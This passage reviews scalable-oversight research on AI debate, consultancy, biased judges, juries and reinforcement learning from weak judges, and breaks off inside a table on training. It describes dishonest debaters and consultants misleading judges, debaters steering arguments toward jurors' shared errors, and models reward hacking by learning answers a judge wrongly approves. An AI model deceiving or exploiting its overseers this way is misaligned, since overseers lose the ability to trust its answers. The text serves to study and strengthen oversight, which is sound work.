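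"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the liar was credited with a win if any wrong digit would have worked. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

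The liar succeeded mostly by passing off another digit as an 8 or a 9, probably because of the rules. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. An honest debater needs to know that evidence refuting the lie exists and be able to show it to the judge.

### The economic precedent

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) is an economics paper that studies informants with opposing interests. In the earlier example, a salesman can show a certificate of a product's grade, from 1 to 5, or stay silent. A naive buyer doesn't treat silence as a bad sign and assumes the average grade of 3, so a salesman whose product is graded 1 or 2 can mislead the buyer by saying nothing.

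If a rival also has a copy of the certificate and wants the buyer's estimate to be as low as possible, the naive buyer learns the truth in every case. The salesman shows the certificate if the grade is 4 or 5, and the rival shows it if the grade is 1 or 2. If the grade is 3, neither gains by showing it, but the buyer's guess is already right. Milgrom and Roberts showed more generally that competition between informants can make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication.

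The result depends on whether both informants have the evidence and whether the buyer can verify it. If the rival has no copy of the certificate, a salesman with a bad grade can stay silent as before. If anyone can forge a certificate, the buyer has only two conflicting stories. The experiments below differ mainly in how far they meet these conditions.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even an honest and capable debater may know a conclusion is false but be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020.

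For example, Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob has run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors. The judge can only check whether one number divides another. Alice splits the range of possible factors in half and says neither half contains one. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one half, but may have no feasible way to tell which, so he has to guess. He would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach a factor. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, so she can win without being more capable than Bob. In this case Bob could explain the quick test to the judge, but many questions have no such shortcut.

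Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proved two results about debaters with limited computation. The first concerns doubly-efficient debate, which they introduced in 2023. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, which stays manageable as questions grow, and a liar gains no advantage from exponentially more. This improves on the PSPACE theorem, which lets the debaters compute without limit. But the honest debater must have a feasible step-by-step way to work out the answer, so that it can compare its steps with the liar's, and Bob has no such procedure for finding the factors.

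Their prover-estimator debate, from 2025, addresses obfuscation more directly. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability of each instead of having to name a false one. If an argument has a thousand independent steps, the estimator can rate each step 99.9% likely and still give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being sound. They prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps make little difference to the conclusion. The thousand-step argument is not stable, and neither is a correct proof with the same structure, so an honest prover would need to find a stable argument for a true claim.

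### The first experiments, 2022–2024

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used difficult questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with short excerpts. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not help. A quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments, but these workers were no more or less accurate than the others.

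The writers in that study hadn't responded to each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers also picked the 16 best judges from a pool of 32 and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the excerpts answered 74.8% of questions correctly, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments again made no significant difference.

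Later researchers used the same kind of story but hid it from the judge, who saw only the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Software confirmed that each quotation came from the story, so the debaters couldn't invent passages, though they could still lie about what a passage meant.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Another version of the experiment replaced the human debaters with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo in three-round debates. To make it more persuasive, the researchers had it write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. In consultancy,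 both studies assigned the single adviser the wrong answer half the time.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 54% | 76% |

Without any help, Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% and their model judges 48%. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without help, but nearly all their judges started close to even odds.

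In the debates between people, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges weren't just reading it piece by piece. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked evidence they could have used. Michael and colleagues therefore expect more skilled debaters to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

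When Khan and colleagues varied the models' persuasiveness, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the honest side more, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that honesty has an advantage in debate, but it comes from debates with verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer is correct.

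The judges in these experiments also lacked only information that the debaters had. They could reason as well as the debaters, or nearly so, and they had no strong opinion to overcome, unlike the judges Carro and colleagues studied. A person who oversees a much more capable system may have all the same information as the system and still not understand it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended tests of debate to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. They used weaker language models as judges and compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random, but it compared less favourably with the judge answering alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* cites the study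 as evidence that debate can do worse than direct answering when the judge has the same materials as the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues describe debate's effects in such settings as weak or null.

### Why consultancy is a weak baseline

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on how often the experimenter makes the consultant lie. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Since judges were right 74% of the time overall, they must have accepted an honest consultant's answer about 88% of the time:

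½ × 88% + ½ × 60% = 74%.

Now suppose that the consultant may argue for the answer it believes and is right 90% of the time. If the judges react to true and false arguments as before, their accuracy rises to

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%,

which is slightly better than the 84% they achieved with debate. A judge who believed everything this consultant said would do even better, with 90%. By forcing the consultant to defend a falsehood half the time, the experimenter removes the information in its choice of answer, which for a capable source may be most of the information it has to offer. Michael and colleagues chose this design deliberately, as a worst case of what can happen when a model learns from human approval.

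### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, and they gave the judge all the information that the stronger models had. Their judges marked solutions to programming problems and grid puzzles as correct or incorrect. The debate had a different form from the earlier ones:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees.
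3. The two exchange arguments for two rounds.
4. A weaker model reads everything and decides whether the solution is correct.

The critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win or lose together, so the game isn't zero-sum, unlike the one Irving and colleagues proposed. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy flatters a judge that approves nearly everything. For each kind of verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", one calculates

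F1 = 2 × right verdicts of that kind / (2 × right verdicts of that kind + all wrong verdicts),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 74 out of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 74%. Its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The table shows how debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the judge's when the judge reads only the solution, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as running through the code with a new input, when it reached a right verdict.

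| Debater and judge | Task | Critic's lead (points) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19 | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 16 | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 12 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | −6 | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
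| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 1 | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs. It had no significant effect on the other two, although the experiment could have missed a gain of less than three to five points. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, such approvals fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts. The judges seldom rejected correct solutions under either protocol.

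Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that isn't enough for debate to help.

Two of their transcripts illustrate the second condition. In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total of at least n for a tree with n nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge ran through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic pointed out that a three-node tree needs a total of at least 5, the judge worked this out for itself, tried an input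 that neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

In the other transcript, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss-20B judge that a program failed when its input was zero. The program printed 4, but the right answer was 1. The judge could easily have checked this but didn't. Instead, it falsely claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

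These two conditions are a plausible explanation of the results, but five pairs are too few to establish it. Both held in the three pairs that gained and neither held in the two that didn't, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. The three pairs that gained were also the most capable. Another language model, Claude Opus, decided which verdicts involved real checking, and no person verified a sample of its decisions. But a consistent bias in those decisions would not easily explain a fall from 82% to 31%.

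#### How much of the gain depends on the baseline

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judge. The main prompt told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to do its own checking. With a simpler prompt, the judge's macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score under debate barely changed, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. The main prompt had apparently led the judge to reject good solutions when there was no critic. The researchers didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains could also be overstated.

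Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank further with a stronger judge. When Qwen3.5-122B judged the same transcripts, the advantage was 3.3 points with the main prompt and a non-significant 1.9 points with the simpler one. This fits the explanation, because a better judge has less to learn from the critic. Scores under debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 with both judges and both prompts.

Using two consultants instead of one, each independently solving the problem and defending its own solution, made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points for the smaller pair. The benefit of debate therefore doesn't seem to come just from more text or computation.

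#### Rebuttals

The critic's first message accounted for nearly all of the gain. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94–99% of questions. Rebuttals made no measurable difference to accuracy but added to the cost. For the Gemini pair, a full debate cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for the critic's first message alone.

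*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates. Even though debaters in the one-turn version never see each other's arguments, training them to win debates made them more useful to the judge than training them as consultants.

These results don't fit well with the theory that a weak judge gains its power from a long exchange that narrows the disagreement to something simple. The tasks may have been too easy to need such an exchange. A critic can often demonstrate a programming error with a single failing input, which it can give in its first message. Rebuttals might matter more when the objection itself needs defending, or when the critic is lying. Elasky and colleagues tested neither case. Their critic was free to give its honest opinion, and it mostly erred by failing to notice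 a flaw.

### Letting the sources change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, from July 2026, replaces the contest with a joint search for the answer. Two strong consultants begin with different answers. In each turn, they identify the point their disagreement depends on, exchange evidence about it, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then the judge gives a verdict.

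The researchers used hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one consultant was initially right. They tested two pairs of consultants, with the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B as judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
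| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

On these questions, picking one of the two consultants' answers at random would be right half the time, so debate gave the judges essentially no help in choosing between them. Disagreement resolution did 12.9 points better than debate, but an overseer who knew which consultant was usually more accurate could have done even better by accepting that consultant's first answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges also did better when they read two separate arguments with no discussion.

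The researchers tested how the result depends on the judge by adding GPT-4, a stronger one, and using only the GPT-4o and Claude pair as consultants. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge for each set of questions, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. They attribute this to stronger judges benefiting from competing arguments, and weak ones more easily accepting a consensus.

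The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judges adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants persuaded each other of the right answer. The paper assumes that the consultants are generally reliable, and the protocol might be useful with sources that are honest but fallible. It offers little protection against dishonest ones, because a liar who persuades the other consultant also gets the judge's approval, whereas in a debate the honest side keeps arguing.

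### Checking whether debate will help

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge before using debate on a new kind of question. An overseer could do this as follows:

1. Collect a sample of the questions with known answers, and have the proposer answer them.
2. Have the judge mark each answer without seeing any criticism.
3. Have the critic mark the same answers separately, and compare its macro-F1 with the judge's.
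4. If the critic is better, show its objections to the judge and read a sample of the judge's verdicts to see whether it tests them.

The sample has to be fairly large, because a hundred or so problems can reveal a large difference between critic and judge but not one of three or four points. With 120 puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 14-point gain was about 6 to 23 points. With 976 programming problems, the interval for the larger Qwen pair was about 10 to 18 points.

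If the critic is no better than the judge, the overseer needs a better critic, since more rounds are unlikely to help. If the critic is better but the judge doesn't check its objections, the overseer could try a different judge or ask the critic for objections that are easier to test, such as a specific input that makes the program fail. If the critic is better and the judge does check its objections, one critique per answer may be enough.

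An overseer who trusts the critic might not need the judge. In the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic's message was within three points of the critic's own, so the overseer could have used the critic's verdicts directly with little loss. The overseer needs the judge when the critic might be dishonest, but comparing scores on honest critiques doesn't show whether the judge can catch dishonest ones. To test this, the overseer can plant false objections to correct answers among the real ones and count how many the judge accepts.

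## Working with judges whose errors are known, alone and in juries

An overseer can test a judge on questions with known answers to see whether its mistakes follow a pattern. If they do, the overseer can correct the judge's verdicts or combine them with those of judges who make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues ran the most direct test of both ideas. They chose questions on which about half the judges would start with a false belief, then measured how debate, voting and discussion changed the judges' answers.

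### People who start out wrong

The questions cover ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and the discovery of planets around other stars. For each one, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, such as that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements, in which the false one fits the false general statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s centred on exploratory research.

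Each participant picked one of two general statements and then one of two specific ones, read a debate or questioned a consultant about the specific pair, and picked again. After the debate, one group instead answered a question about a different pair on the same subject.

| Protocol | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |
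| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 people | 11 people |

Only the second row shows a statistically significant change. Misinformed people (those who had picked the false general statement) improved most, from 20% to 44%, while the others went from 62% to 70%. Consultancy changed more minds than debate, but about equally in both directions. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, even though their accuracy fell slightly, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

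The debate result is less impressive than the 16-point gain suggests, because this group happened to start well below chance. It finished with 53 of 92 answers right, and guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The misinformed people were still wrong more often than right. Debate corrected many more errors than it caused, but a single person's verdict was still unreliable.

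An overseer could use people's stated confidence to decide which of these verdicts to accept. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the question in groups, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85. The overseer could accept those more confident verdicts, about 28% of the total, and send the other questions to someone else. The same rule would be risky after consultancy, which made people more confident without making them more accurate.

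### The same debates before weaker models

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight language models. In one version, the models answered from their existing beliefs. In another, the researchers put a true or false general statement in each model's instructions and told it to answer from that perspective.

| Judge | Own beliefs, before debate | Own beliefs, after debate | False belief, before debate | False belief, after debate |
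|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 44.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 11.3% | 17.5% |

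Among the models with their own beliefs, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain.

The small models lost accuracy mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% of the time when it came second. It chose the first argument about 70% of the time whether or not that argument was correct, so its verdicts contained almost no information about which side was correct. Llama had the same bias, with accuracies of 83.3% and 42.4%, but it chose the first argument more often when that argument was correct.

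An overseer can detect and correct this error without an answer key by showing the judge each debate in both orders and accepting only verdicts that stay the same. If the two verdicts were independent, Llama would be consistent on 45% of questions and right on 79% of those. Gemma would be right on only 44% of its consistent verdicts, because its verdicts contain no useful signal to recover. But Llama was right on 74% of all the questions before it read any debate, so an overseer who corrected the bias would gain little over one who skipped the debate.

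### Reversing a misinformed judge

When its instructions included the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 8.1% of the time after the debate. Anyone who knew which copies had these instructions could reverse their verdicts and be right 92% of the time, compared with 79% for Sonnet after debates when it used its own beliefs.

The extra accuracy comes from the researchers, who knew which general statement was false when they wrote the instructions. Copies that received the true statement were right 93% of the time. An overseer who also knew this could give every judge the true statement, or work out most of the answers directly, since the false specific statements conflict with the true general one.

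An overseer who hadn't written the instructions would need another way to find the misinformed judges. The overseer couldn't identify them by their confidence, which averaged 80 out of 100 after the debate, compared with 82 for the copies with the true belief. Comparing verdicts would separate the judges into two groups that usually disagree, but it wouldn't show which group was right.

As with agreement rates, a very short answer key would resolve this. Three questions on the same subject with known answers are enough to tell a judge with 8% accuracy from one with 93% accuracy about 98% of the time. So in subjects where people can check the simpler claims but not the harder ones, an overseer could sometimes know which judges' verdicts to reverse, provided those judges are as wrong about the hard claims as about the simple ones.

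The misinformed people in the experiment were much less predictable than Sonnet. Reversing their answers before the debate would have given 80% accuracy, but reversing them afterwards would have given only 56%, because the debate had already corrected many of them. An overseer who measured this group's error before the debate and reversed their answers afterwards would do only slightly better than chance.

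It is also unclear whether the models held the beliefs they expressed. They had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how the models handled these conflicting instructions. Sonnet's 8% may therefore reflect obedience more than mistaken judgement.

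### People who trust the model too much

A more natural error is to defer to a capable model when it is wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early experiment suggesting that people could avoid this. Participants answered hard four-option questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about long stories that participants had only five minutes to look through.

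| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result and 18–28 points higher than people alone. Participants said it helped to ask the model for specific facts before asking for an answer, and to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation.

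The experiment was small, with five people and a hundred questions per condition for each task. In each group of five, the researchers excluded one person who scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%), because they wanted to study people who know less than the model. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which an overseer of a more capable model couldn't do.

*Confirmation bias* proposes a simpler explanation for the results, that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. A rough calculation supports this for the exam questions. If people know 43% of the answers and guess the rest, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57%, as they did alone. If they instead give the model's direct answer whenever they don't know, they score

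0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%,

which is almost exactly what they scored with its help. The same calculation predicts 72% for the story questions, below the actual 77%, so people may have added something more there, for example by checking the model's quotations against the text.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalysed the conversations. On exam questions, people who got the answer right sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. There was no such difference on the story questions. This is only weak evidence against questioning the model, since people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. If people mostly contribute facts the model lacks, their contribution will shrink as models learn more.

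#### Two experiments with a model that is right 75% of the time

The same researchers then ran two experiments with questions on topics participants would know little about: medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options, and the model's direct answer was right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. Their accuracy rose from 55% alone to 71% after talking to the model, still significantly below the accuracy of always accepting the model's direct answer. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This produced no significant overall gain, but these participants were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, a comparison the researchers hadn't planned.

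In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read the model's answer and argument, then spent about twenty minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half also received a list of research questions written by the model, meant to help them check its argument. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

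In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after doing the research, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that finding support for any one of the model's claims may have made people trust its conclusion.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen it. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer kept the others from scoring higher. Still, an overseer with the resources should ask some people for a verdict before showing them the model's answer.

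#### Correcting for deference

An overseer who knows how often people defer can partly correct for it. In the first experiment, people rejected the model's answer in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong, or 37.5%. Together with their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers. If one person disagrees with the model, the odds that the model is right fall from 3 to

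3 × 0.18 / 0.375 = 1.4,

or a probability of 59%. The person's verdict is informative, but the overseer should still accept the model's answer.

Several dissenters are stronger evidence than one. The table compares an ordinary majority vote with a rule that rejects the model's answer if more than 27% of people disagree with it. At 27% dissent, a large group's votes are equally likely whether the model is right or wrong. The calculation assumes that people dissent independently, at the rates above.

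| Number of people | Majority vote | Rejecting the answer at 27% dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 79% | 68% |
| 101 | 75% | 99% |

A majority vote in a large group is only as accurate as the model, because most people accept its answer whether it is right or wrong. In a large group, rejecting the answer when more than 27% of people dissent corrects for this, much as a high price for a painting could be surprisingly popular with only a quarter of the votes. In a group of seven, this threshold backfires, because two dissenters exceed it, and at least two people would reject a right answer more than a third of the time. Requiring three dissenters out of seven would do about as well as a majority vote.

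The 99% is far too optimistic, because on some questions the model's wrong answer will convince almost everyone, and on others its right answer will look doubtful to many. In 20 of the 72 cases above, the model had also argued for the right answer during the conversation, so the person deserves only part of the credit. But the direction of the correction should hold more widely, so if people are known to defer too much, a sizeable minority of dissenters is a reason to check the model's answer.

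The overseer needs an answer key to estimate the two rates of dissent, and both rates depend on how persuasive the model is. If a new model persuades people to accept more of its wrong answers, the old threshold will miss more of those answers.

### The case for juries

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether overseers could reduce such errors by pooling several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, or letting people discuss a question first.

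Voudouris, Witte and Akata make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues discuss. A dishonest debater can steer the argument toward a single judge's systematic errors, but if jurors have different biases, the debater has to find a claim that misleads most of them at once.

Suppose each juror is wrong on 2% of possible questions. If the jurors' errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong on only 0.12% of questions, and a majority of seven on about one in 190,000. If they are all wrong on the same 2%, the jury is no harder to mislead than a single juror. Even with independent errors, a debater who can find the questions the majority gets wrong could still win on all of them. The benefit of a jury therefore depends on how much the jurors' errors differ and on how hard it is for debaters to find those questions.

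A juror also has to be right more often than wrong on the question at hand. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, rhetorical manipulation moved human verdicts by 8.6 points. A shift of that size toward the false side would lower the accuracy of a person who is normally right 57.6% of the time to 49%, and adding more such jurors would then make the verdict slightly worse.

### Juries of people

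Carro and colleagues tested human juries by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate but had not spoken to each other before giving the verdicts counted here. When votes counted equally, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people under any protocol. Both gains were statistically significant.

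Most of the gain comes from the debate. To find out what voting adds, one can compare the juries with single judges after the debate. Condorcet's formula for three independent voters is

3p² − 2p³,

where p is the accuracy of each voter. It predicts 61.3% if p is 57.6%, as in the main debate experiment, and 66.7% if p is 61.3%, as in the larger sample. The actual results of 62.5% and 65.3% fit well, so these juries performed about as well as independent voters should.

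With only 72 juries, however, the standard error is nearly six points, so the results are also consistent with no benefit from voting. Weighted voting was right in 47 juries, just two more than equal voting.

The votes in Bowman and colleagues' experiment suggest that people share errors. If the four people using the model had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, an equal vote would have been right about 92% of the time on the exam questions and 93% on the story questions. The actual votes, weighted by confidence, were right 78% and 86% of the time. All four people had consulted the same model, which may explain part of the gap. But votes without the model also fell short of the accuracy expected from independent errors, by 8 and 12 points, so people shared errors even when they worked alone.

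Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In the groups that talked for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71, which could make confidence a worse guide to who is right. Another 105 people each discussed the question with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An overseer with three people available would therefore do better to collect their votes separately, which also saves time.

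### Juries of models

For the model juries, Carro and colleagues gave some judges the true general statement and others the false one. In half the juries, the misinformed judges had a majority of one. Most juries contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse juries used five models from three companies and gave each judge a different demographic persona.

| Jury | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
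|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, equal vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| 7 copies, equal vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| 3 copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| 7 copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| 3 copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| 3 diverse judges, discussion | 59.8% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
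| 7 diverse judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

(The rows for discussion without forced consensus give the average accuracy of the individual judges.)

Debate did not significantly improve any of these juries, and final accuracy was not significantly higher with seven judges than with three. When all votes counted equally, three-judge juries were right 95% of the time if the informed judges had the majority and 12% of the time if the misinformed judges did.

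But the design left little room for a larger jury to help. Individual judges were right about half the time because the researchers had misinformed about half of them. Even with independent errors, judges with 51% accuracy would reach only 51.5% in a jury of three and 52.2% in a jury of seven. Carro and colleagues did not test juries of models with their own beliefs, though such models are right far more often. The best evidence on those juries is still the SLMJury experiment, in which voting barely improved on the best judge.

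Forcing the judges to agree made them significantly less accurate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. The researchers counted the 4% of juries that failed to agree as wrong, which explains part of the drop. An overseer who used a majority vote in those cases would lose less accuracy.

Even when juries didn't have to reach consensus, copies of one model tended to conform. In three-judge juries of copies, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 26% of the time and corrected wrong ones 18% of the time. In diverse juries of three, they abandoned right answers 19% of the time and corrected wrong ones 26% of the time. With seven diverse judges, these rates were 11% and 28%, and discussion raised the judges' accuracy significantly, by six points.

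This supports the argument that a jury needs different kinds of judges, but it doesn't show which differences matter, because the diverse juries varied both the models and the personas. The diverse judges also followed their false instructions less closely, so they started out more accurate. Their final accuracy of 64.3% is far below the 85–93% that the same five models achieved before the debate when answering from their own beliefs, so the discussion only partly undid the effect of the instructions.

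Carro and colleagues did not test the main claim for juries, which is that a jury is harder to exploit than a single judge. They did not try voting with diverse models, and their debaters argued for fixed statements without knowing what the judges believed. A test would need debaters who are free to look for claims that mislead most of the jurors.

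## Training a model on a weak judge's verdicts

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a judge scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the judge is another AI model, researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Other scores can replace verdicts, as in the peer prediction experiments.

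Training breaks the assumption that a source stays the same while the judge uses it. If the judge approves some kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give more of them, and the error rate the overseer measured before training no longer applies. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns more reward without doing the task better.

### How training finds the judge's errors

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions it receives and gives wrong answers to the other 40%. Of these wrong answers, 5% are of a kind that the judge always approves by mistake. The judge is right about everything else, so its error rate is 40% × 5% = 2%.

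An approved answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected answer earns 0. In a common simplified model of reinforcement learning, the probability of each answer after a round of training is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β sets how far one round moves the model. If β is 1.1, each round triples the odds of an approved answer.

| Rounds of training | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are right | Judge's error rate |
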